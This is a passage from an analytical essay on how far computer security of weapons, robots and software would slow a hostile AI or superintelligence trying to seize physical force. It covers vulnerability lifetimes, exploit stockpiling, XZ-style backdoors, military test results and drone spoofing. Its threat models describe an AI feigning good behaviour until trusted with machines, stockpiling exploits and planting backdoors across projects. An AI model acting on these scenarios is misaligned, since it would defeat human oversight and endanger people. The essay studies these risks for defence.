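Security matters most against an attacker of middling strength, one that might win or lose without the machines. For a given *h*, the benefit of hijacking, *h*(1 − *a*), is largest when *a* is zero and the attacker has no other route, but an attacker that weak would usually be bad at hijacking too. If the two probabilities rise together, say with *h* always equal to *a*, hijacking adds *a*(1 − *a*). That is about 5 percentage points at *a* = 0.05, 25 points at *a* = 0.5, and 5 points again at *a* = 0.95.

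The assumption of independence leaves out several factors, whose effects don't all go in the same direction. The most important is that nobody knows which attacker to expect. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds, a strong one with *a* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.38, and a weak one with *a* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.02. The averages are 0.5 for *a* and 0.2 for *h*. Putting them into the formula gives a total of 0.60, so hijacking seems to add 10 points. Calculating each attacker's total separately gives about 0.97 and 0.07, which average 0.52. Hijacking then adds only 2 points, because the attacker that is good at it hardly needs it. This calculation illustrates the critics' objection, which is a good one if attackers come in only those two kinds.

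However, RAND's researchers, again as quoted by The Sociable, thought that a capable adversary might use several methods together. Hijacked machines that could never win a war might still delay the response to another form of attack. If hijacking had no chance of succeeding alone (*h* = 0) but raised *a* from 0.30 to 0.40, the formula would give security no value, even though it was worth 10 percentage points.

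Trying one route can also interfere with the others. A failed attempt to take over an air base could provoke governments to switch off the data centres before the AI tried anything else. An attacker that foresaw this might leave the weapons alone until very late. Weak security might tempt a less careful attacker to act too early, and the warning could save a great many people. But that would be a poor reason to leave the weapons insecure, because the early attack could do great harm if it succeeded.

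The calculation therefore doesn't determine how much security is worth. Someone who thinks the first hostile AI will be overwhelmingly strong can accept the whole calculation and still spend nothing on securing drones. But it does show that this person must believe attackers of intermediate strength are unlikely or will never get the opportunity to attack.

### Breaking in, being put in charge, and building

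An AI could get control of physical machines by breaking into them, by having their owners put it in charge, or by building new ones. Arguments about whether security matters are often confused because people have different methods in mind.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) covers machines that already exist or soon will. Millions of robots are in use, including self-driving cars, delivery drones and household machines. Vermeer and colleagues worry about combining them with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. An adversary state or a rogue AGI might exploit a flaw common to many robots and turn them against the country they work in. One scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle about a third of the container traffic of the United States. Few of these robots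 are weapons, so there are far more machines worth hijacking than any army has. However, a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do little harm, and Vermeer and colleagues expect most robots to bring more benefit than risk.

They write that such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from serving an attacker. Hacks and updates call for different defences. Good security can prevent a hack, but an update may come from the manufacturer, correctly signed, and contain a hostile AI that the manufacturer believes to be safe. The robot's security software would detect nothing wrong with that update.

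The secretly loyal robots that Forethought describes are a military case of the same problem, since they might pass their security tests before the army deployed them. A superintelligence loyal only to itself would likewise not need an exploit, because it would have real credentials and give orders through the proper channels. Owners might give it a great deal of control this way, since an army or company that keeps people in every decision may lose to one that doesn't.

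Security engineers have some defenses against this because they already guard against dishonest employees. They limit what any one user may do, require a second person to approve dangerous actions, and record who ordered what. Vermeer and colleagues compare a compromised robot to an insider. But these methods depend on the insider not being much cleverer than the people checking, and on most of the other insiders being honest. If the same AI gave the orders, approved them and kept the records, no one else would be checking it. Preventing that mainly requires deciding what to entrust to AI and finding out whether it is trustworthy.

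Their list of possible rules includes both kinds of defence. A robot that accepts software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station is harder to break into. Banning AGI from robot controllers and using narrower software instead would stop owners from putting an AGI in charge, even one they trusted. Limits on a robot's speed and strength would help in either case, because they reduce the harm it can do, no matter who commands it.

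None of this would stop an AI from building its own machines, which is how Bostrom expected a superintelligence to arm itself. Vermeer and colleagues explicitly leave out robots that a hostile state makes at home and sends to war, and hidden factories raise the same difficulty. Inspecting weapons makers and closely monitoring who buys components, and with what money, could help. Computer security would help indirectly by making it harder for the AI to steal money and hardware for a factory, or to break into someone else's factory and change what it produces.

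Computer security therefore mainly protects against break-ins. It does less about machines that people hand over to an AI, and little about machines that an AI builds. If breaking in were very difficult, an AI that could wait might behave well until owners put it in charge of their machines. Waiting would be risky for the AI, because its developer could retrain or replace it in the meantime. But if it did gain control this way, strong security could help it by keeping people from taking the machines back. That is a reason for the separate, encrypted channel that Vermeer and colleagues suggest, which would let authorised people steer a robot to safety after it had gone wrong, although the channel would also give intruders another target.

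## How common are serious flaws in deployed software, and how long do they last?

A small share of programming mistakes are vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, cite estimates of 3 to 20 mistakes per thousand lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) gives a careful early count of vulnerabilities alone in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. It found 140 reported vulnerabilities over seven and a half years, or about 6.6 per million lines. At that density, a program of ten million lines would contain 66. The true number would be higher, since the count covers only flaws that somebody had found and reported by 2005.

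An attacker can use a flaw only while it lasts. It begins when a programmer writes it and ends on each machine when the owner installs the patch. In between, someone has to find it, and may keep it secret. Researchers have measured these stages separately and on different software, so adding their figures would not give a meaningful total.

### How long flaws stay in the code

Ozment and Schechter searched OpenBSD's archive of old versions to find when each flaw had entered the code. Of the 140 flaws they studied, 87 were already there when the study period began in May 1998, and half of those went undiscovered for at least another 2.6 years. The real figure must be longer, because this one leaves out flaws that were still hidden when the study ended and doesn't count the time that flaws existed before May 1998. The study covers only one system, and Ozment and Schechter had no way to measure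 how hard people were looking for flaws.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, used a much larger sample of 5,914 flaws from 11 open-source projects. Tracing so many flaws to their origins by hand would have taken too long, so they estimated each flaw's age from the history of the code that the fix changed. They checked the method on 1,171 flaws whose origin was already on record. Its estimates for individual flaws were often off by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out, and the average was about four months too high.

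The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years. It ranged from 2.1 years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to 8.7 years in Tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic. The encryption library OpenSSL averaged 7.1 years and the programming language PHP 7.9. Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which the share of flaws still in the code after *t* days is

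e<sup>−*t*/1501</sup>.

Half of the flaws are gone after about 1,041 days, and about 9% remain after ten years. Under this distribution, a flaw that has survived for eight years is as likely to be found next month as one introduced last week. Long use is therefore poor evidence that a piece of code is safe.

The sample's main weakness is that it contains only flaws that people eventually found, fixed and catalogued. It also leaves out commercial software with secret code, which includes most of what runs in weapons and power stations. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* gives a looser bound from a separate sample of 3,663 flaws, half of which went unfixed for more than a year.

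### Secret exploits and second discoveries

An attacker who has found a flaw needs to know how long it will stay secret. RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart got rare access to the records of an anonymous group that develops exploits, covering more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They checked whether the flaw behind each exploit had become public, then estimated how long such flaws stay secret with the statistics that demographers use for life expectancy.

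The average exploit lasted 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The Intercept (2017) reported that severe flaws were no more likely than minor ones to be fixed quickly, and that flaws in widely available programs were no shorter-lived than others. Once the group had a suitable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit.

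These data all come from one group, which may be unusual. An exploit seller named Brown told Motherboard, in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that the average shelf life was closer to one year and never more than three. RAND's data partly support Brown, because the exploits the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The 6.9-year figure may describe exploits that a very good team finds itself and keeps secret, which are probably the better comparison for a superintelligence.

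Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often outsiders found and published the same flaws. Outsiders did so for about 5.7% of the stockpile in a typical year, less than 1% in a typical 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate than the yearly 5.7%, using a different kind of record: more than 2,600 flaws that people had reported in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. Two separate parties had reported 12.7% of these flaws overall, including 10.8% of those in Chrome and 21.9% of those in Android.

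Their first version put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher. After critics commented, they rechecked the data and found that many of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports by one person or output from Google's automatic testing. The corrected rate still has problems. Once the maker fixes a flaw, nobody can find it again in the new version, which lowers the rate. But people who hunt for rewards tend to search the same popular programs with similar tools, which raises it.

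The two studies cover different flaws, so they disagree less than they seem to. Neither measures how often two spies secretly hold the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises this objection to RAND's figure, which counts only flaws that became public.

A low rate of rediscovery lets an attacker who wants to hijack an army collect exploits and wait. In Forethought's illustration, five exploits are enough to hack 10,000 robots. At RAND's yearly rate of 5.7%, and if the five flaws are independent, the chance that outsiders publish none of them within a year is 0.943<sup>5</sup>, or about 75%. Over 90 days it is about 96%. But RAND's rates come from a time when people did nearly all the searching. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance that all five stay unpublished for a year would fall to 3%.

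Keeping exploits usable also takes work, because a routine update can break one by accident. In a later study of a US military cyberweapons programme, RAND estimated that maintaining at least five working weapons would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years. A superintelligence could presumably maintain them for less.

### From a fix to a fixed machine

When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Machines that still run the old version may be in more danger than before the patch came out.

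Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report measured how quickly organisations fixed flaws in firewalls and other devices at the edge of their networks. Attackers were already known to be using these flaws, but organisations fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year, and the median time to fix them was 32 days. Other flaws probably take longer to fix, because organisations have less reason to hurry.

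PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites. Its developers released fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026. Two days later the scanning service Censys still counted more than 34.4 million vulnerable installations, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* cites estimates from two million to more than five million vulnerable hosts. One host can run many installations, but a gap this wide suggests that nobody had a reliable count of the exposed machines.

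Many owners had no ordinary update to install. About 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the developers no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Some Linux suppliers and the PHP developers adapted the fix for older versions, but owners had to learn about these fixes and apply them.

Physical machines usually get fixes more slowly than websites. The RAND cyberweapons study found that minor software updates came out every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. If a flaw is found at a random time and the maker waits for the next regular update to fix it, the average wait is half the interval, or 10 days for a phone and 89 days for a control system. The owner must then install the update, which can mean stopping a plant.

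### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and XZ

Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in April 2014, was a missing check in the encryption software OpenSSL. To test whether an encrypted connection is still open, one computer can send the other a short text along with its length, and the other sends the text back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the text. A stranger could send one character, state a length of 64,000, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and sometimes the server's secret key.

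Heartbleed took only a few lines to fix, but it mattered because so many others had built on the same code. About 17% of the web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable. The flaw had been in released versions for two years when it was discovered. Herr and colleagues note that a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. It let attackers read memory but not give commands, although a stolen key could help them break in later.

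The main difficulty with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021, was finding the vulnerable code. The flaw was in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to log events. A logged message could contain a reference to another computer, and the library would fetch and run the code it found there. An outsider only had to get the right text into the log. Players took over some Minecraft servers by typing it into the game's chat.

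A patch came quickly, but many organisations did not know they had Log4j because it was inside products they had bought, often as a component of another component. Google's engineers found that more than 35,000 Java packages depended on the vulnerable code, most of them indirectly, through another package. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the federal panel that investigated, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used it. An army that buys drones from a dozen makers could have the same difficulty listing the software inside them.

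Someone deliberately put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. One unpaid maintainer had looked after the tool for years. In 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that the maintainer was too slow, and Jia Tan eventually got the right to publish new versions. Two versions from early 2024 contained hidden code that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

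Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should, investigated, and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few machines in everyday use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Installing updates promptly would have made this attack worse, because only people with the newest version were exposed. A rival attacker who found the backdoor could not have used it, because it worked only with the original key. The attack took more than two years of helpful work on a single project, which is a lot of effort for people. An AI that could run many copies of itself might do the same in hundreds of projects at once, and how often it would succeed can't be estimated from studies of accidental flaws.

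### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The more serious of the two PHP flaws was in how PHP handled a program running out of memory. PHP stopped what it was doing and jumped to a clean-up routine, which treated half-finished data as complete. An attacker who controlled that data could, in some setups, run commands on the server without logging in.

The problem dated back to a 2012 version of PHP. At 14 years, it was old but not extremely unusual. If the lifetimes of PHP's flaws follow an exponential distribution with the 7.9-year mean that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, about one in six lasts at least 14 years.

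PHP's developers had seen signs of the flaw in 2024, while fixing problems found by an outside security audit. Nobody had shown how to attack it, every proposed repair risked breaking other software, and the work stalled. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) gives the fullest account. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. On 24 August, the security company Wiz found another way to attack it, and OpenAI found one more in September.

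Calif's researchers used an AI model to search for flaws, but a human decided where to look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. People also had to judge the reports and choose the repair. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). Besides the real flaws, the developers had to handle more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

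The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October, after giving Linux suppliers and hosting companies time to prepare. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) describes how information about the flaws and the fix got out early. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread on forums, and the developers brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. The next morning the security company Chainguard released repaired software more than six hours early, so attackers could study the fix before most owners could get it. Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision, saying that other researchers had been consulted first.

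Attackers had made millions of attempts by 22 October, Root.cz reports, and the security company VulnCheck soon had a working exploit that combined both flaws. The first successful attacks on record came on 24 October, against three decoy servers that a researcher at Perplexity had set up and, according to Clubic's *PHP2Shell*, configured to be easy targets. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed both flaws as exploited two days later. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, and no sign of mass exploitation.

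Part of the reason is that the attack was hard to carry out. An intruder had to know the exact version and build of PHP, and a real server handling many requests is less predictable than a decoy. Some owners, including London's Metropolitan Police, also took their sites offline until they could patch them. One consultant told ITPro that earlier break-ins could still come to light.

The outcome is mildly reassuring about ordinary criminals, who had a few days' notice and mostly ran tools that did not work. It is weaker evidence about a very capable attacker, who could have found the flaw years earlier and used it on a few chosen servers without anyone noticing. Still, it shows that a critical flaw in tens of millions of installations does not necessarily give attackers control of that many servers, even when the method is partly public.

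### Can people find them all?

If a program has few flaws, each fix makes the next flaw harder to find and defenders could eventually fix them all, but if the supply is practically endless, each fix still leaves an attacker many others. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) argued that the records of known flaws could not rule out an endless supply. In three of the four operating systems he studied, he found no convincing evidence that people were finding flaws more slowly over time.

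Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD partly to answer him, and got a different result. Among the flaws already present when the study period began, reports fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Their best-fitting model implied that people had found about two-thirds of these old flaws, which would leave roughly 40. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both became more secure, but not that today's developers necessarily write safer code.

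A falling number of reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing flaws in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Results from fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it, also suggest that flaws don't run out quickly. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe how fuzzing found a batch of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019. A newer tool then found more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively.

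Much of the disagreement goes away once old code is separated from new. In code that nobody changes, the number of flaws is finite and every correct fix lowers it. Most programs keep growing, though. If programmers add *a* flaws a year and each flaw lasts *L* years on average, the number present at any time settles at about

*a* × *L*.

If programmers add 50 flaws a year and each lasts 4.1 years on average, about 205 are present at any time. If better searching cut the average life to six months, there would be 25. Searching can therefore make flaws scarce, but it can't eliminate them unless programmers also stop adding new ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no sign of such a change by 2020. The average age of flaws when fixed was rising by about 43 days a year, which is consistent with people finding flaws at random in a growing body of code.

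The flaws found in 2026 suggest that many were still undiscovered when people began using AI to search for them. The 2024 audit of PHP found 27 problems, 17 of them security issues, according to Heise's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*, although the auditors checked only the most critical parts of the code. From July to October 2026, the developers published another 15 vulnerabilities. A better search method would produce a burst like this whether it was clearing a limited backlog or had found only a small fraction of the remaining flaws. To tell which, researchers would have to keep searching equally hard and see whether the numbers fall.

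Researchers can also estimate how many flaws a program has from the overlap between independent searches. Suppose two teams each find 50 flaws. If 40 are the same, the program probably has about 63 flaws (50 × 50 / 40). If only five are the same, it probably has about 500. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are much easier, both teams will find those, and the estimate will be too low. Ablon and Bogart likewise thought that the small overlap in their data could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find.

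Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP flaw on the same day. This is weak evidence that serious flaws are few, since it is one case and became famous partly because of the coincidence. Two teams using similar AI models may also look in the same places and miss the same things. A public comparison of everything that several AI systems found in one program would be far more useful.

Counts of reported flaws are a poor measure of how many flaws software contains. They usually come from the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number and grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024. One entry can cover several mistakes. A single Linux entry, for example, includes errors made in five places over eight years. Many fixed bugs never get an entry. The automatic testing tool syzkaller has led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux, and most of those bugs have no CVE number. A program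 may also have more entries than another only because more people have searched it for flaws.

The catalogue also does not show whether an outsider can reach a flaw on a given machine, or how many owners have installed the fix. It cannot include flaws that intelligence agencies and criminals keep secret. It probably lists few flaws in weapons software, because manufacturers rarely let outsiders study that software.

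## How secure have weapon systems proved when tested or attacked?

Most of the public evidence about security flaws in weapons comes from the US military's own test teams, which try to break into new systems before troops get them. The teams' reports are secret, but *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), from the US Government Accountability Office, summarises a selection of them from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing in those years had flaws serious enough to endanger the system's mission.

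GAO didn't name the systems and warned that no single example applies to all weapons. Some programmes may also have fixed their flaws before the system entered service. GAO counts radios and satellites as weapon systems, along with aircraft, ships and combat vehicles, so someone who breaks into one doesn't necessarily gain control of a weapon.

### How the test teams got in

The tests took place late in development. The testers could play a stranger on the network, a dishonest crew member, or a visitor with physical access but no account, such as someone touring a warship. They assessed whether the system kept them out, whether its operators noticed, and how well the operators responded and recovered. If nobody noticed the attack, the testers told the operators about it and then judged their response.

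A two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and could manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. Some systems did better. One kept out remote attackers but not insiders or visitors.

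The teams mostly used simple methods. The Pentagon sorts attackers into four levels of skill, and the testers stayed below the highest level. Several systems contained commercial or free software whose default password had never been changed, so the testers looked it up on the internet. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though a Pentagon test official told GAO that such times mean little because a determined enemy could spend months trying. Another system limited what ordinary users could do but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

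These flaws are much cruder than the unchecked message length in the hypothetical drone described earlier, and an attacker who knows the factory password doesn't need a zero-day. The tests therefore show little about how much more a superintelligence could do, but they do show that people could break into many American weapon systems of that period without one.

Operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". A third team briefly disabled a system by rebooting it, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In one case the intrusion alarm correctly flagged the testers, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red.

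An attacker could more plausibly keep control of a weapon long enough to matter if its owners don't know they have lost it, because they won't try to take it back. The attacker would probably lose this advantage by using the weapon, since a crew is much more likely to overlook a strange log entry than a launcher firing at its own side.

The programme offices already knew about some of the flaws. One office had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws again to take control. Officials said they had worked out a solution but for some reason nobody had put it in place, and they blamed the contractor. Another test team used ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

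Security flaws in weapon systems are slow to fix, even when everyone involved is trying. One programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a patch could take months, because a faulty one might be catastrophic in an aircraft or a missile. Some deployed systems can receive new software only when they return to particular locations.

The tests demonstrated reading and disabling more clearly than hijacking. The 100 gigabytes are an example of reading, and the reboot is an example of disabling. In some tests, just scanning a system shut parts of it down. The team that took over the terminals came closest to a hijacking. But none of GAO's examples involves aiming or firing a weapon, and full control of a radio network is very different from full control of an air-defence battery.

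Many programme officials believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. They pointed to the safeguards they had installed, but testers routinely defeated safeguards that contractors had set up badly. Several officials noted that weapons typically have no direct internet connection. This gives some protection, but radio and radar receivers also take in outside signals, and a weapon may be linked to another system that is online.

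Officials whose programmes had been tested also complained that the testers got more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA) replied that testers have limits on time and money that enemies don't, and that the inside information partly makes up for those limits.

### What has improved since 2018

Until about 2014, the Pentagon concentrated on protecting its networks and office computers, and many weapons had no high-level security requirements. Test officials told GAO that some programmes tried to avoid security tests by arguing that they had no such requirements to meet. The test results from 2012 to 2017 therefore mostly describe weapons designed under the old rules. Later weapons could be more secure, but the old ones will remain in use for a long time.

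By 2021, a selection of newer programmes had carried out or planned more security testing during development than past programmes had. But according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), three of the five programmes whose contracts the auditors examined had signed them without any cybersecurity requirements, and a contractor only has to deliver what the contract specifies. The auditors asked the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps to write guidance on including these requirements in contracts. The Army published its guidance in 2022, but in May 2026 Navy officials said that theirs would be ready by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

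The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has more recent results. Six of the 12 systems that DOT&E assessed for survivability passed, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. The sample is small, and if the true rate were still 30%, at least six of 12 systems would pass by chance about 12% of the time. Survivability also covers threats such as missiles, jamming and chemical weapons, so the pass rate doesn't measure computer security alone, although DOT&E attributes the year's failures mainly to cyber vulnerabilities.

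The military's red teams, which imitate enemy hackers during exercises, were also finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. This is encouraging, but *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reported the same finding for fiscal year 2018, when the test office estimated that defences were not improving as fast as enemies' abilities. The 2026 report adds that the red teams need more resources, so part of their difficulty may come from that shortage rather than from stronger defences.

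Teams that tested the physical security of military sites had less trouble. On nine missions in fiscal year 2025, they found weaknesses at several facilities that would have let an intruder attack the computers inside. A superintelligence would need a human accomplice or a robot to exploit these weaknesses.

Fast-tracked weapon programmes have tended to postpone security tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 23 costly programmes on a fast track intended to take no more than five years. Of the 19 whose security assessments it compared, only four had completed the recommended ones, or planned to, before moving to their next stage. The previous year, the figure was three of 12. The number of traditional major programmes that completed their key assessments on time also fell.

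One of the late programmes is a new radar for all 76 of the Air Force's B-52H bombers, which are due to fly through the 2050s. The Air Force plans to run two key security tests of the radar after production starts, when flaws are harder to fix. It will therefore be committed to building the radar before it knows whether the design is secure.

### Three drones

Incidents in the field are fewer and much less well documented. In December 2009, The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from American Predator drones. They used SkyGrabber, a $26 program normally used to capture films and music from satellite internet links. The drones sent their video unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable receiver could pick it up. The militants only intercepted data, and officials found no sign that they had interfered with a flight.

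American officials had known since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s that Predator drones sent unencrypted video, but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. In 2012 Wired reported that only 30% to 50% of Predators and their successors, the Reapers, sent fully encrypted video. The Pentagon took well over a decade to fix the flaw, although the fix required no new science.

The second case is far more serious if Iran's account is true. In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's control link, which put it on autopilot, then sent it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said that a small difference in altitude between the two places had damaged the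 drone's underside, which the Iranians hid in their television pictures.

US officials said that the drone had malfunctioned. The United States certainly lost control of it, but neither side has published evidence that would settle whether Iran took control. The drone's condition fits a controlled landing better than a crash from high altitude. However, military receivers can use encrypted navigation signals, which are very hard to forge, and a drone of this kind would normally also have inertial sensors that track its movements without any outside signal.

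In June 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys tested false GPS signals on a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. A GPS receiver works out its position from the timing of faint signals from several satellites. The civilian signals carry no signature, so a receiver can't easily tell a good forgery from a real signal. The team transmitted from a hilltop roughly 600 metres away while the drone hovered. The false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so its flight computer made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground.

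The team moved the drone without breaking into its software or sending it a command, but this limited form of hijacking would not have let them fire a weapon or change a target on a list. The test also doesn't confirm Iran's story, because the test drone used civilian GPS. The weakness was in the signals the flight software relied on, so even mathematically proving the software correct would not have removed it.

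Electronic interference can affect many machines at once, though diverting a drone is much easier than choosing where it will strike. On one night in November 2024, Ukraine's air force counted 188 Russian drones. It shot down 76 and lost track of more than 90 others, which it attributed mainly to electronic warfare. A few flew towards Belarus. Some of the lost drones may have been decoys without warheads, but the defenders still seem to have stopped a large share of the attack without breaking into any software.

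### The US Army's new battlefield network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Troops use it on wireless tablets to reach planning tools, data and communication apps, according to The Defense Post. In July 2025, the Army announced that the prototype contract had gone to a team led by Anduril, the maker of the Altius drone, whose partners include the software companies Palantir and Microsoft (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

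On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo on the prototype of NGC2, a battlefield communication system. He judged that it had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). According to the memo, the Army should treat the prototype as a "very high risk", partly because an enemy might get in and stay undetected (Reuters, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo says*, 2025).

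*Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, Particle.news' summary of the press coverage, lists the main faults. Any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no record of what users did, and several third-party applications contained severe flaws. Access rights and activity records are basic precautions, but a new generation of suppliers had evidently repeated failings similar to those the test teams found in older systems from 2012 to 2017.

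According to Collins (2025), the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the service had worked with the developer to sort and mitigate the flaws. Particle.news reports that most of the repairs took days or weeks and that one application still needed work. Anduril said the memo described an outdated version. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

These answers are compatible with the memo, because it described an early prototype and security reviews exist to find such faults before soldiers depend on the system. But Palantir's answer covers only its own part of the network, and the memo also found faults in the access rules and in other companies' applications.

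The memo described weaknesses rather than an attack, and there is no known case of anyone using them to read data, disable the network or hijack anything. The flaws would most obviously have helped a spy, who could have read everything without leaving a trace. An intruder who could also alter the data might have sent soldiers to the wrong place. An intruder could have commanded weapons directly only if some of the connected machines obey orders sent over the network.

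Since then the Army has expanded NGC2 quickly. It has tried the network in exercises with two divisions, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead work on the layer through which systems share data, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The prototype cost $99.6 million, and the Army has asked for $904 million in 2027 to extend it, according to Army Times' *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argues that the biggest risk is moving too slowly.

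Security checks have expanded too. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Army officials say that teams scan new software continuously and that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the network's defences alongside its trials. These checks are a reasonable answer to Chiulli's complaints, but automatic scans are best at finding familiar kinds of flaw, and the evidence that the repairs worked comes from the Army and its suppliers.

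Military systems can enter service with known weaknesses, as an earlier Army network, WIN-T Increment 2, shows. It was part of a $12 billion programme and reached 11 combat brigades, according to IBTimes UK's *US Army's $12bn mobile internet network contains cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The Pentagon's test office wrote that the network had improved but still had vulnerabilities, and that these put the wider defence network at risk because so many systems were connected (Fortune, 2016).

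Connections between weapon systems matter more to the takeover argument than a badly protected drone does. Army officials have long complained that their drones, vehicles and air-defence systems could not exchange data, but this also meant that an intruder would have had to attack each system separately. A common network could let an intruder reach many of them from one place. It could also make it easier for defenders to spot intruders and cut them off centrally, provided the network keeps proper records.

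### Do the tests make weapons look too weak or too strong?

The programme officials were right that testers have advantages. Testers may be given design documents and accounts that an enemy would have to steal, and they can work on the system without risk of being shot at or arrested. A small militia would do much worse than the testers did, so the tests probably exaggerate the danger from that kind of attacker.

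But the tests also left a lot out. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Teams short of time take the easiest way in and don't look for others. The tests GAO reviewed generally left out industrial control systems, which may run a ship's engines and fire-fighting equipment, and they did not cover counterfeit parts. One team could not attack the contractor's network, although the weapon used it, and another was not allowed to attack through classified networks.

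Some of these limits remain. DOT&E rated 10 of the 26 test efforts it assessed in fiscal year 2025 as inadequate or only partly adequate. Those ratings cover every kind of testing, but the problems the office lists include networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers. In an earlier statement quoted by MeriTalk, the office acknowledged that its red teams were less capable than the most advanced real attackers.

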